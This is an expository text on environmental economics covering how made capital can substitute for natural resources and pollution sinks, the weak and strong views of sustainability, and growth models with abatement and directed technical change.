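Nitrogen fertiliser shows how substitution can ease the shortage of a resource while adding pollution to a sink. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat, because fields needed nitrogen and Chile's nitrate deposits would not last. About a decade later the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air, and in 1913 Carl Bosch's team at the chemical company BASF opened a large-scale factory using the process. Crops grown with synthetic nitrogen now feed roughly half of the world's people.

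Much of the incentive to replace Chilean nitrate came from the market. Farmers already paid for nitrate, so anyone who could make it more cheaply stood to get rich. The German government also paid for new plants in the First World War, when the British navy cut off supplies from Chile. But nobody charged farmers for the nitrogen that washed off their fields, which helped push the world past its nitrogen boundary. Ammonia factories also make most of their hydrogen from natural gas and coal, and account for about 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

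When the scarce resource is a pollution sink that firms can use for free, they have little reason to look for substitutes. This was true of ozone-destroying gases, which were also cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave firms a reason to switch by setting a timetable for cutting production and restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Rich countries later agreed to pay the extra costs of poorer ones, and the United States also taxed the gases from 1990.

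Once companies knew that the old gases would disappear, they could count on customers for new ones. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making the old gases. Electronics firms had used one of them to clean circuit boards, and they switched to water-based cleaners or to soldering methods that made cleaning unnecessary. For refrigerators, chemical companies developed gases that spare the ozone layer, but many of these trap over a thousand times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.

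Sulphur is the clearest case of capital substituting for a pollution sink. Coal contains sulphur, which burns to form sulphur dioxide and falls as acid rain. A power station can fit a scrubber, which sprays wet limestone through the exhaust gas and turns most of the sulphur into gypsum, which is used in plasterboard. It can also buy coal with less sulphur. In 1990 the United States Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations at about half the 1980 level and let companies trade emission permits.

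Companies that could cut their emissions cheaply now earned money by cutting more than required and selling the spare permits. Many chose low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which railways had begun to carry cheaply, and the cuts cost less than most forecasters had expected. American power stations emitted 15.7 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and less than 1 million in 2020, while the economy roughly doubled. Stricter rules and cheap natural gas caused much of the later fall.

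Fertiliser makers could rely on an existing price, but for ozone and sulphur, governments had to create the scarcity by law before anyone would pay for a replacement. Governments also let firms choose among several replacements, which cost little compared with the value of a refrigerator or a month's electricity.

Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to avoid in this way. Sulphur makes up at most a few per cent of most coal, and a power station can remove it and still burn the rest. Carbon provides most of the heat in coal, so avoiding the emissions means either capturing more than two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of good coal or getting electricity from something else.

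## Can made goods replace nature?

A country that sells its coal and builds schools with the money ends up with less natural capital and more skills. Later generations may be better or worse off, depending on whether the schools can make up for the lost coal and the air pollution from burning it. Economists have two rules for judging such exchanges.

Weak sustainability, the idea behind Hartwick's rule, allows people to use up natural capital as long as they invest enough to keep total capital from falling. Strong sustainability requires that natural capital, or the part of it that cannot be replaced, not fall, no matter how much people build.

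Both rules allow growth, but under the strong rule output can keep rising only if emissions intensity keeps falling. Under the weak rule, an economy can also let a sink degrade and make up for the loss by investing.

### Adding up a country's savings

The World Bank tests the weak rule with *adjusted net savings*:

adjusted net savings = net saving + education spending − depletion of fuels, minerals and forests − damage from carbon dioxide.

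Net saving is what a country saves after replacing its worn-out buildings and machines. Ordinary accounts treat most education spending as consumption, but the World Bank counts it as investment in skills. If net saving, including this investment, stays below zero for years, the country is probably running down its wealth.

The table shows two imaginary countries, each with an income of $100 billion a year. Each government requires its country's largest lake to hold at least 5 milligrams of oxygen per litre so that fish can live in it.

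| $ billion a year | Mining country | Forest country |
|---|---|---|
| Net saving | 12 | −3 |
| Education spending | 4 | 3 |
| Depletion of fuels, minerals and forests | −7 | 0 |
| Carbon dioxide damage | −2 | −1 |
| **Adjusted net savings** | **7** | **−1** |
| Oxygen in the lake (mg per litre) | 2 | 9 |

The mining country passes the weak rule but fails the strong one, because sewage and fertiliser have used up most of the oxygen in its lake. Adjusted net savings does not include lakes, so this damage does not affect the country's result under the weak rule. The forest country looks after its lake and forests, so it passes the strong rule, but it fails the weak one because its roads and machines are wearing out.

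Whether the mining country passes the test depends on the price of carbon. It emits 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which costs $2 billion at $40 a tonne, roughly the price the World Bank has used. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage at $190 a tonne in 2023. At that price the emissions cost $9.5 billion, and adjusted net savings fall from $7 billion to −$0.5 billion. Even at $40 a tonne, capital per person can fall. If the country owns capital worth $500 billion, saving $7 billion adds 1.4%, which is not enough to keep up with population growth of 2%.

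Xiao (2026), in *Global Trends and Heterogeneity in Modified Adjusted Net Savings*, tracked adjusted net savings from 1990 to 2021, leaving out education spending, which can otherwise dominate comparisons between countries. The world total rose a great deal in current dollars, partly because prices rose and economies grew. As a share of GDP, it fluctuated, and the typical country's figure was close to zero. Poorer countries had lower and more volatile figures than rich ones. So, excluding education spending, many countries save barely enough to cover what they use up.

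For the question of sinks, the omissions in Xiao's series matter more than these results. The only sink it covers is the one for carbon dioxide. It leaves out the harm from soot and other fine particles, as well as nitrogen in rivers and acid in the ocean, so a country could fill all of those sinks without lowering its adjusted net savings.

The Pacific island of Nauru tried something close to the weak rule. Miners dug up its phosphate for most of the twentieth century, stripping the soil and forest from about four-fifths of the island. The government put part of the income into a trust fund, which at its peak held over a billion Australian dollars for roughly ten thousand people. By the early 2000s, bad investments and overspending had used up most of the fund. The weak rule doesn't prevent people from losing the capital they receive in exchange for nature, and Nauru could not turn that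 capital back into soil and forest.

### Which nature to keep

Compliance with the strong rule is also hard to measure, because forests, fish and clean air have no common physical unit. Adding up their value in money can hide losses. If a country cuts down half its forest and the price of forest then doubles, the total value hasn't changed, so the country still meets the rule.

Another solution is to set a separate physical floor for every natural asset. Almost nobody defends this, because it would forbid all mining, and even building a house on an unimportant meadow. Herman Daly, who supported strong sustainability, called this version of it "absurdly strong".

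Most supporters instead want to protect *critical natural capital*, the part of nature that people can't do without or replace. In *Weak versus strong sustainability*, Neumayer (2025) looks for assets that provide essential life support and that people can destroy irreversibly, and names biodiversity, the global climate and the ozone layer. The weak rule would apply to the rest of nature, so people could trade it away.

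In *Some Truths Don't Matter*, DesRoches (2019) examines four main arguments that manufactured capital can't replace natural capital. DesRoches concludes that three fail and that the fourth, the argument from critical natural capital, can't be judged until that term is clearly defined. Philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what makes an asset critical.

One general argument, from Daly, is that if made capital were a near-perfect substitute for nature, people would never have bothered to make any, because nature had already given them the equivalent. This only rules out perfect substitution. A farmer with a good spring may still dig a well, because the spring supplies a limited amount of water.

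Somebody also has to choose the floor. For the climate, "must not fall" could mean no more net emissions from today, while a floor set at an even chance of staying below 2°C would allow another 1,050 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Protecting an asset also uses money that could have paid for hospitals. Some economists therefore propose a *safe minimum standard*, under which people should keep enough of the asset for it to survive unless the cost is intolerable. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to destroy the asset, but does not specify how high a cost is intolerable.

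Neumayer recommends a separate measure for each critical asset instead of one index of strong sustainability. That makes sense for pollution sinks, since cleaner rivers don't offset more carbon dioxide in the air.

### Can machines do a sink's work?

Made goods can replace nature in production, when machines do a job nature used to do, and in wellbeing, when people lose something natural and other goods make up for the loss.

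A sewage works breaks down waste as a river does. It blows air through tanks where bacteria eat the waste, so a few hectares of concrete and pumps do what would otherwise take many kilometres of flowing water. The substitution isn't complete, because the bacteria are still natural and the pumps need electricity, which may add carbon dioxide to another sink. But cities have relied on such plants for a century, so made goods can largely replace this sink in production.

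For the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, the nearest replacements are sunscreen and glass roofs. Traeger (2007), in *Sustainability, Limited Substitutability and Non-Constant Social Discount Rates*, points out that counting these as full replacements assumes people don't care whether they sit in the open air or under glass. Even if glass blocked the same rays, people might feel they had lost something. Traeger therefore considers the most important difference between the weak and strong views of sustainability to be how far made goods can replace nature in people's wellbeing.

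Traeger models wellbeing with the same formula as the production function with a constant elasticity of substitution σ. If σ is above 1, people could get some wellbeing from made goods alone, which Traeger identifies with the weak view. If σ is below 1, wellbeing falls to zero without nature, which fits the strong view.

Traeger found that when made goods grow faster than nature, the strong view eventually gives people less reason to save nature for the distant future. In the earlier numerical example with σ = 0.5, an extra unit of nature at first adds 0.1 to wellbeing. As made goods accumulate, this rises towards 10 and levels off, because wellbeing itself approaches a ceiling. With σ = 2 it rises more slowly but without limit. It passes 10 only after made goods have grown about 12,000-fold, which takes more than 300 years at 3% growth. Until then, the strong view gives people much more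 reason to save nature.

### What if people need a minimum?

A constant elasticity of substitution σ implies that substitution is as easy when nature is nearly gone as when it is plentiful. But people need some minimum of water, food and tolerable temperatures, and no number of cars can make up for having less. Economists represent this by subtracting a minimum M from nature's services N, so that only N − M can be traded off against made goods.

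Suppose substitution is fairly easy when nature is abundant, with an elasticity of σ₀, which is above 1. Once made goods are plentiful, the elasticity is approximately

σ = σ₀(1 − M/N).

The table uses σ₀ = 1.67 and a minimum of a fifth of today's services.

| Nature's services left | σ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 |
| 75% | 1.22 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0 |

So an economy can start on the weak side of Traeger's line and cross to the strong side by using up half of its nature, even if people's tastes and technology stay the same.

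People's willingness to pay for nature's services would give them little warning that those services were nearing the minimum. If made goods grow by 2% a year and nature's services shrink by 0.5%, the value of each unit of those services in terms of made goods at first rises by 1.6% a year. The rate is still only 1.7% when half of the services are left, but it reaches 2.7% at a quarter and 7.5% at 21%, because each further loss then takes a large share of the little that people have above the minimum.

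The minimum, M, need not limit growth. In this model, made goods can keep raising wellbeing without limit as long as nature's services stay above M, because σ₀ is above 1. The model therefore supports the intermediate position, which protects a minimum of critical natural capital and allows free trade-offs above it. But nobody has measured M, and the results depend heavily on it.

### Estimates for production

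Markandya and Pedroso-Galinato (2007), in *How Substitutable Is Natural Capital?*, modelled each country's income as produced from machines, skills, land and energy. They combined these inputs in stages, which allowed land and energy to differ in how easily they could be replaced. Across 67 countries, the elasticity between land and a bundle of machines and skills was generally around 1 or higher, which they interpreted as fairly easy substitution. Their estimated elasticity for energy was 0.48. With the weights in the earlier example, fixed energy use and no technical progress, that elasticity would cap output at about eight times its starting level.

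Comparing countries is a risky way to estimate σ. The Netherlands is rich with little land, partly because it has good ports and stable institutions, but the estimates may wrongly attribute its wealth to capital replacing land. It also buys food and animal feed grown on other countries' land, which the whole world can't do.

Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2018), in *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*, checked the methods of 18 such studies and found at least nine kinds of problem. Many studies used national totals, which don't show whether a country's energy use fell relative to capital because its factories installed better machines or because its people bought fewer energy-intensive goods. Most also ignored the effect of a large industry's demand on the price of its inputs. Several assumed one formula without testing others, and some relied on data from before the 1973 oil crisis.

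The word "substitutes" also causes confusion in this literature. Cohen and colleagues report a 1995 reanalysis by Thompson and Taylor in which capital and energy were substitutes in 144 of 148 cases. Here the word means only that firms use more capital per unit of energy when energy becomes more expensive. An elasticity of substitution of 0.3 meets that definition, although it would put a ceiling on output if energy use couldn't grow or become more efficient.

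Cohen and colleagues considered only two studies reasonably reliable. For Canadian metal and cement producers, Dissou and Ghazal's estimated ranges for substitution between capital and energy lie between 0.13 and 0.69. Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte found clean and dirty energy fairly easy to substitute for each other in 26 countries. These findings are compatible because a cement maker can't cut its heat use by much but may be able to get the heat from a cleaner source, and switching sources matters more for the carbon sink.

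Studies of single plants will underestimate how easily a whole economy can replace natural resources with made goods. A coal-fired power station can hardly replace coal with anything, but a country's electricity industry can close the station and build wind farms.

Because good estimates are scarce, Cohen and colleagues also looked at engineering evidence. In rich countries, energy use per tonne of paper, steel and cement fell by about 1–1.5% a year. American cement makers cut their energy use per tonne by 30% between 1970 and 1997, and measures that would pay for themselves could save another 11%. But industry's total energy use worldwide rose by 79% from 1973 to 2014. Farm yields rose by 2–3% a year for about four decades, as farmers used more fertiliser, more water and better seeds in place of land. More recently, yields of the main crops rose by 0.9–1.6% a year, but doubling crop output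 by 2050 without clearing more land would need 2.4% a year.

They concluded that substitutability was probably low to moderate, and Cohen and colleagues (2019) kept that conclusion in the published version. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Rising energy use shows that demand grew faster than efficiency, not that σ is low. Energy is also less than 3% of costs in most industries, so many firms have had little reason to look for substitutes. The evidence on energy use also leaves out cleaner ways of producing energy.

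### Estimates for wellbeing

Economists estimate substitution in wellbeing from surveys. They ask people how much they would pay for, say, a cleaner lake, and compare the answers of richer and poorer groups. If made goods replaced nature easily, extra income would raise the offers only a little. In the constant-σ model the relationship is exact:

income elasticity of willingness to pay = 1/σ.

Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, collected 735 pairs of average income and willingness to pay from 396 studies. Where incomes were 1% higher, people would pay about 0.6% more, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 0.7. This income elasticity of 0.6 implies a σ of about 1.7. The elasticity ranged from about 0.4 for water purification and waste treatment, which implies a σ of about 2.5, to about 0.9 for spiritual and religious values.

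Sinks therefore look easier to replace than anything else in the data, but the category covers services such as cleaning a river, which people can replace with bottled water or a treatment plant. They cannot buy a replacement for a stable climate. The surveys also cover small changes, with the rest of nature left in place. If people need at least a fifth of today's services, the same answers imply a σ of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

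Drupp and colleagues combined the elasticity with estimates of how fast made goods grow and ecosystem services shrink, and found that the value of ecosystem services, measured in made goods, rises by about 1.7% a year. A World Bank estimate of the value of forests, excluding timber, had assumed constant prices. Allowing for this rise over a hundred years increases the estimate by about 40%.

A rising price does not by itself mean that nature is holding back growth. What matters is the share of all value that comes from nature, which changes at a rate of

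(income elasticity − 1) × (growth of made goods − growth of nature's services).

With an elasticity of 0.6 and a gap of 2.8 percentage points between the growth rates, nature's share of what people value falls by about 1.1% a year, even though each hectare of forest becomes more valuable. With an elasticity of 2, the share would instead grow by 2.8% a year, and the shortage of nature would increasingly hold back wellbeing.

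Economists disagree about which figure to use. In *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (2024), Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues note that surveys point to about 0.4–0.8, while some experts have used values up to 2. Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson, who used 2, argued in 2008 that an average over many services is misleading because the least replaceable ones count for more as they become scarce. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that the survey average will hold for centuries.

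Drupp and colleagues (2024) propose a default for governments comparing the costs and benefits of policies: the value of nature's services rises by 1% for every 1% that incomes grow relative to those services. If incomes grow by 2% a year and the services stay constant, their value also grows by 2% a year. A discount rate of 2% cancels this growth, so 100 years of benefits are worth 100 times one year's benefits today. Under the usual practice of holding the value constant, they are worth only 43 times as much.

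History is a rougher test. If people couldn't replace nature, their lives should have got worse as ecosystems declined. In 2010, Ciara Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues pointed out that average human wellbeing had instead improved, and called this the environmentalist's paradox. *Beyond the environmentalist's paradox and the debate on weak versus strong sustainability* traces the dispute to the question of whether made capital can replace nature. The improvement is evidence against the claim that every loss of nature harms people on balance. It is weaker evidence about critical assets, because food production grew over the same period and damage to the climate or soils can take decades to affect people.

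### Beliefs about the future

Neumayer has argued since the 1990s, and still argues in the 2025 edition of his book, that evidence cannot settle whether made goods can replace nature. Both sides rely on beliefs about future substitution and technical progress that, he argues, no observation can prove false. Hormio's *Keeping Options Open for Future Generations* describes how these beliefs affect climate economics. Even the choice of a discount rate depends partly on whether growth in material benefits can make up for environmental damage.

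The claim is right about the general positions, because evidence can't disprove either one. A century without a substitute for some natural asset doesn't refute the belief that people will eventually find one for every asset, since the discovery could still come later. The belief that some part of nature is irreplaceable also survives each new substitute, because another part may still be irreplaceable.

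More specific claims can be proved wrong, as the fear of a nitrate shortage was. One affordable machine that did the work of a particular sink would refute the claim that no machine ever will. Optimistic claims become testable when they include a date and a cost, for example that companies will remove carbon dioxide from the air for under $100 a tonne by 2040. Researchers can also measure whether a lake has fallen below its floor, or how firms respond when a resource becomes more expensive. But they can't observe how people would cope with much less nature than anyone has lived with.

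Although the core of the dispute can't be tested, Neumayer finds substitution more plausible for natural resources, and non-substitution more plausible for environmental amenities and nature's capacity to absorb pollution. One reason to agree is that resources usually have a price, which rewards people for replacing them, while most pollution sinks don't.

The lack of a price also makes σ hardest to measure for sinks. Economists usually estimate it by watching firms respond to changing prices. Most firms have used the atmosphere for free, so Cohen and colleagues argue that few have ever faced its true scarcity. Comparing countries doesn't help either, because they all share one atmosphere, whereas some have ten times as much farmland per person as others.

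Tipping points make estimates from normal times even less reliable. Firms that don't know a threshold is near will treat the sink as easy to replace until it fails, so an economist studying their behaviour would estimate a high σ. Researchers can now study some real responses to carbon prices, but these mostly show how cheaply firms can cut emissions. They provide almost no evidence of how far made goods could compensate people for a badly damaged climate.

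## Can output keep growing while pollution falls?

If people can't replace a sink, output can keep growing only as long as emissions per unit of output (emissions intensity) keep falling. Since the 1990s, economists have built sinks into growth models to study what could cause that fall and whether its cost would stop growth. *Abatement* is the effort people put into lowering emissions intensity, for example by installing scrubbers or building sewage works.

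### Why cleaner industries only buy time

Brock and Taylor prove in a few lines that a shift of spending from steel to services can only delay a limit on emissions. Let sᵢ be industry i's share of output and aᵢ its emissions per dollar. Total emissions are

E = (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ)Y.

The sum in brackets is an average, so it can't be lower than the intensity of the cleanest industry, a_min. If emissions must stay below B, then a_min must stay below B/Y. As output Y grows without limit, B/Y shrinks towards zero, so even the cleanest industry's emissions per unit of output must fall towards zero.

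Suppose half of an economy emits 1 kilogram of pollution per dollar of output and the other half emits 0.1. If all spending moved to the cleaner half, emissions would fall by 82%. If output then grew 3% a year, emissions would return to their old level after 58 years.

Between 1971 and 2001, the United States cut emissions of its six main regulated air pollutants by 25% on average while GDP rose by 161%, so emissions per dollar of GDP fell by about 71%. Brock and Taylor thought this fall was far too large to be explained by a change in the mix of industries, so most of it must have come from cleaner production methods.

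### When abatement technology improves by itself

The simplest of Brock and Taylor's four models adds pollution to Solow's standard model of growth. In the Green Solow model, society spends a fixed share of output on abatement, and abatement technology gets better every year for reasons outside the model. In the long run,

growth of emissions = growth of output per person + population growth − improvement in abatement technology.

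Emissions fall only if abatement technology improves faster than total output grows. For example, if income per person grows by 1% a year, population grows by 2% and abatement technology improves by 5%, emissions fall by 2% a year.

American data give a rough test of whether emissions per dollar of output can fall faster than output grows. Output grew by about 3.7% a year between 1940 and 1998. Emissions per dollar fell by roughly 6.7% a year for particles, 3.7% for sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and organic vapours, and 1.6% for nitrogen oxides. Total emissions therefore fell for particles, stayed roughly level for the middle group, and more than tripled for nitrogen oxides. The declines per dollar include the effects of regulation and of changes in the mix of industries, so they probably overstate how fast technology improves by itself.

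In this model, spending a larger share of output on abatement lowers income but not its long-run growth rate. An economy that spends 0.5% of output on abatement ends up with about 16% more consumption per person than one that spends 10%.

The model also explains why pollution might rise before it falls, even if policy never changes. A poor economy with little capital at first grows faster than abatement technology improves, then slows down.

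In the model's example, pollution fades from the environment by 10% a year, so any steady fall in emissions eventually lowers pollution. Carbon dioxide emissions must also fall fast enough to stay within a carbon budget. For an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C, abatement would have to improve about 4 percentage points a year faster than output grows.

### When it does not improve

Nancy Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, studied an economy that can cut pollution only by spending more on abatement. In Brock and Taylor's version, an economy that could produce F if it ignored pollution spends a share θ (theta) of that on abatement. Then

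Y = (1 − θ)F and E = (1 − θ)^β × F,

where β is above 1 and measures how well abatement works. Emissions per dollar of output are (1 − θ)^(β−1), which approaches zero only as θ approaches 1. The table shows how much of its potential output the economy must spend.

| Cut in emissions per dollar | Share spent if β = 3 | Share spent if β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 68% | 4.6% |
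| 99% | 90% | 9% |
| 99.97% | 98% | 15% |

If intensity fell 8% a year for a century, the economy would reach the last row of the table. Abatement takes a rising share of output in both columns, but with β = 50 the increase has little effect for a very long time. At 3% growth, potential output rises 19-fold over that century, so people can spend 15% of it on abatement and still be far richer.

In Stokey's example, which uses β = 3, pollution policy slows growth from 4% to 1.6% a year. Brock and Taylor object that this value makes pollution far too important in production, because a tax on it at the right rate would take a third of national income. With β = 50, which better matches what the United States actually spends on abatement, growth falls only from 2% to 1.94%.

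Models of this type predict that abatement costs will keep rising, but the data show little sign of this. American spending on pollution control rose quickly until the second half of the 1970s and then stayed below 2% of GDP. In *The Green Solow model*, Brock and Taylor (2010) report that European spending also averaged 1–2% of GDP, while sulphur emissions per unit of output fell by about 10% a year. They also point out that American emissions per dollar of output fell for about 25 years before total emissions of several pollutants peaked, whereas in Stokey's model emissions per dollar stay constant until regulation starts.

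Flat costs are weaker evidence of better abatement technology than they first seem, because with β = 50 the American pollution cuts of 1971–2001 would have raised abatement's share of output by only about 2.5 percentage points. Official figures also understate the burden, because the United States lost some of its dirtiest industries. Brock and Taylor cite a more detailed model by Dale Jorgenson and Peter Wilcoxen, in which environmental rules slowed American growth by almost 0.2 percentage points a year over 1973–1985. The data favour some improvement in abatement technology, but they don't rule out a slow rise in costs.

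People must also be willing to give up some consumption for cleaner air. Stokey found that emissions fall in the long run only if doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half. If the value falls by less, people choose more goods over cleaner air.

### Stokey's condition on the return to capital

Stokey concluded that lasting growth depends on whether ever-stricter pollution regulation is compatible with a constant return on capital. People invest only if the return covers wear and tear on the capital and compensates them for delaying consumption.

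Suppose growth comes only from adding capital K, and without pollution rules each extra machine would add as much output as the last. If total emissions may not rise, the economy must abate more with every machine it adds, and output then rises only in proportion to

K^(1 − 1/β).

With β = 3, a tenfold increase in capital cuts the return on capital by 54%, so investment eventually stops being worthwhile and growth ends. With β = 50, the same increase cuts the return by less than 5%, so growth would fade very slowly.

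Stokey's main model also includes steady technical progress that makes workers more productive. This progress offsets the effect of stricter pollution rules on the return to capital, so the return stays constant and output can keep growing, though more slowly than it would without the rules. Her limit on growth therefore applies to an economy that relies on accumulating capital and has stopped finding better ways to produce or clean up.

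The economists Sjak Smulders and Raymond Gradus, who also assumed that capital alone drives growth, found that growth could continue with constant environmental quality. In their model, an economy that spends a fixed share of output on abatement emits the same total however large it becomes. This in effect assumes that abatement becomes much cheaper as the economy grows, which is doubtful for pollution from millions of cars and boilers.

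### When using less fuel slows growth

In Brock and Taylor's source-and-sink model, energy comes partly from a finite resource, using energy causes pollution, and abatement technology doesn't improve. Emissions can fall only if producers replace energy with capital and labour, which makes production less efficient and so slows growth.

Suppose energy makes up 10% of the cost of output, raw fuel makes up half the cost of energy, and capital accounts for about a third of costs. If labour productivity and population each grow by 1% a year, emissions fall and income per person rises as long as fuel use falls by between 1.8% and 11% a year. If fuel use fell more slowly, emissions would not fall, and if it fell faster, income per person would not rise.

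Faster population growth narrows this range, because it raises emissions and leaves less fuel for each worker. In the example, if productivity grows by only 0.2% a year and population by 1.2%, no rate of fuel use allows both rising incomes and falling emissions. With a fuel share this small, the two aims conflict only when technical progress nearly stops.

That conclusion relies on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between energy and other inputs. If the elasticity is lower, as many industry-level estimates suggest, energy's share of costs rises as energy becomes scarcer, and the range narrows over time.

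### Cleaning up your own mess

In the fourth model, firms get better at abatement by doing it. Each firm finds further cuts more expensive, but what it learns also helps other firms, and the two effects cancel out across the economy. Brock and Taylor call this the Kindergarten Rule model, after the rule that children should clean up their own mess.

Abatement itself pollutes. If a dollar spent on abatement causes one unit of pollution and removes m units, a share 1/m of output is enough to clean up everything, including the pollution from abatement. The long-run growth rate is

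growth = [A(1 − 1/m) − wear and tear − impatience]/ε,

where A is the output from each dollar of capital and ε measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption.

If A = 12%, depreciation is 5%, the rate of impatience is 3% and ε = 2, the economy grows by 2% a year without pollution control. If cleaning up all pollution takes 2% of output, growth falls to 1.88%. If it takes a third of output, growth stops. Progress in abatement keeps this share from rising, but society must keep spending it forever.

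In the model, society should act early against a persistent pollutant and stop emitting it almost at once, because nature removes so little of it, but can wait and tighten the rules gradually for one that fades quickly. The United States eliminated some persistent poisons quickly once it acted, banning DDT in 1972 and the industrial chemicals called PCBs in 1979. By the same logic, governments should have dealt with carbon dioxide long ago.

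### Where researchers put their effort

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Philippe Aghion and two co-authors asked who would produce the progress that these models need. Their model economy combines a clean input, such as wind power, with a dirty one, such as coal power. Researchers choose to improve whichever input they expect to be more profitable.

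A better-developed technology attracts researchers because they can build on earlier discoveries. A larger market also attracts them. But higher prices draw them towards the less developed technology, whose products are more expensive. David Popp's study of American energy patents from 1970 to 1993 suggests that past discoveries matter a great deal. Brock and Taylor report that the average increase in existing knowledge raised patenting by 24%, while the average change in energy prices raised it by 2%.

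The elasticity of substitution σ between the clean and dirty inputs determines which force is stronger. If σ is above 1, researchers prefer to work on the more advanced technology. Fossil fuel technology starts out more advanced, so without government action all research goes into improving it, and emissions grow until the environment collapses. A higher σ makes this outcome worse, because the dirty sector pulls further ahead.

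It also makes the remedy easier. A subsidy can move researchers to clean technology, and once that technology is far enough ahead, they stay there without the subsidy. What happens to pollution then depends on how large σ is. The dividing line is 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of machines in production costs, which they set at a third. This puts the line at σ = 1.5. If clean technology improves by 2% a year and there is no carbon tax, dirty production eventually changes at these rates:

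| σ between clean and dirty inputs | Yearly change in dirty production |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | +0.4% |
| 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.7% |
| 3 | −2% |
| 10 | −11% |

At 1.5 or above, the inputs are *strong substitutes*, and a temporary policy can be enough. Between 1 and 1.5, they are *weak substitutes*. Workers still move to the clean sector, but clean technology also makes the whole economy richer and raises demand for dirty goods, as when people with cheap solar power take more flights, so government must restrain pollution permanently.

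If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. Output then can't keep growing unless dirty production grows too, so avoiding disaster requires stopping growth.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared their results with three positions in the climate debate. Nordhaus favoured modest, gradual measures, and the British economist Nicholas Stern called for strong and permanent ones. The third position, which the paper labels "Greenpeace", was that essentially all growth must end. Their model supports Stern's position if clean and dirty inputs are weak substitutes, and the "Greenpeace" position if they are complements. If the inputs are strong substitutes, it supports a fourth position, that governments must act immediately and decisively but only for a time.

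These results assume that clean technology replaces dirty technology, as a wind farm replaces a coal-fired power station. If researchers can only make dirty machines pollute less, for example by developing scrubbers, subsidies for clean research have to be permanent. Those subsidies slow growth because they draw researchers away from raising output.

### The price of waiting

Acemoglu and colleagues tried σ = 3 and σ = 10 in a numerical version of their model with long-run growth of 2% a year. They defined disaster as 6°C of warming. They compared Stern's discount rate of 0.1% a year with Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%.

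With σ = 10, the best policy switches all research to clean technology immediately under either discount rate, and clean inputs make up 90% of the total within 30 years. With σ = 3 and the lower discount rate, research still switches immediately, but clean inputs take over a century to reach 90%. With σ = 3 and the higher rate, research switches only after about 50 years, the carbon tax rises for over 185 years, and warming peaks at close to 6°C after about 300 years.

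That last path is hard to accept as the best policy. It follows partly from their estimate of climate damage, which they matched to Nordhaus's figures for warming of up to 3°C and then extended to 6°C.

The next table shows what a delay costs compared with starting the best policy at once, as a percentage of consumption in every period.

| Delay | σ = 10, discount rate 0.1% | σ = 10, discount rate 1.5% | σ = 3, discount rate 0.1% | σ = 3, discount rate 1.5% |
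|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.5 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| 20 years | 13.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 30 years | 16.5 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.2 |

Delaying the switch to clean research is harmful partly because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime, leaving clean technology further behind. Suppose σ is 3 and dirty technology is twice as productive as clean. Once research switches to clean technology, the economy takes three years to achieve the growth it would otherwise have had in one. After 35 more years of dirty research, the gap is fourfold and the same growth takes six years.

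The best policy combines a carbon tax, which cuts pollution now, with a subsidy for clean research, which makes later cuts cheaper. Without the subsidy, the initial tax would have to be 40 times higher in the case with σ = 10 and the higher discount rate. Across the four cases studied, relying on the tax alone costs the equivalent of 1 to 3% of consumption.

### How replaceable is dirty energy?

Acemoglu and colleagues argued that σ should be high, though they did not estimate it. They reasoned that people can use electricity from wind for the same purposes as electricity from coal, provided they can store and transport it cheaply.

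*Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination* (2025) reports that Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte studied 26 countries and found elasticities of substitution between clean and dirty energy of between 2 and 3. These values are above the threshold of 1.5, so on this evidence the two are strong substitutes.

The estimate may not hold for an economy that runs mostly on clean energy. It comes from years when wind and solar made up a small part of the power supply and other power stations could cover for them on calm nights. As their share grows, each further increase needs more batteries or power lines. Cheap storage would raise σ, but fuel for long-distance aircraft is likely to stay harder to replace.

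Newer models mostly assume a range of values for σ and check how much the choice matters. *Labour reallocation and production-network recomposition in the green transition* (2026) tries 0.83, 1.67 and 2.5 for substitution between kinds of energy. Under a rising carbon price, the world economy stays stable at the two higher values, but GDP contracts much more at 0.83. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) tries values from 1.5 to 5 when the productivity of fossil energy changes. In the short run, total output responds in much the same way across these values, but the energy mix changes a good deal more at the higher ones. For output, whether σ is below 1 therefore seems to matter far more than whether it is 2 or 3.

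### What the optimistic result depends on

For the carbon budget, though, the difference between 2 and 3 matters a lot. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the environment recovers. In their run with σ = 10, the temperature returns to its pre-industrial level after about 90 years, but real warming lasts for centuries after emissions stop. They acknowledge that carbon dioxide declines more slowly than in their model and that a carbon tax would have to last longer.

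If the atmosphere does not recover, warming depends on total emissions. At σ = 3, dirty production eventually falls by 2% a year. Even if today's emissions started falling at that rate immediately, they would total about 2,200 billion tonnes, twice the budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C. Staying within that budget without a carbon tax would require a σ of about 4.6, or clean technology that improves by about 4% a year instead of 2%. At the measured values, a temporary research subsidy would eventually bring emissions down, but a government would still need to tax or limit carbon to meet the target.

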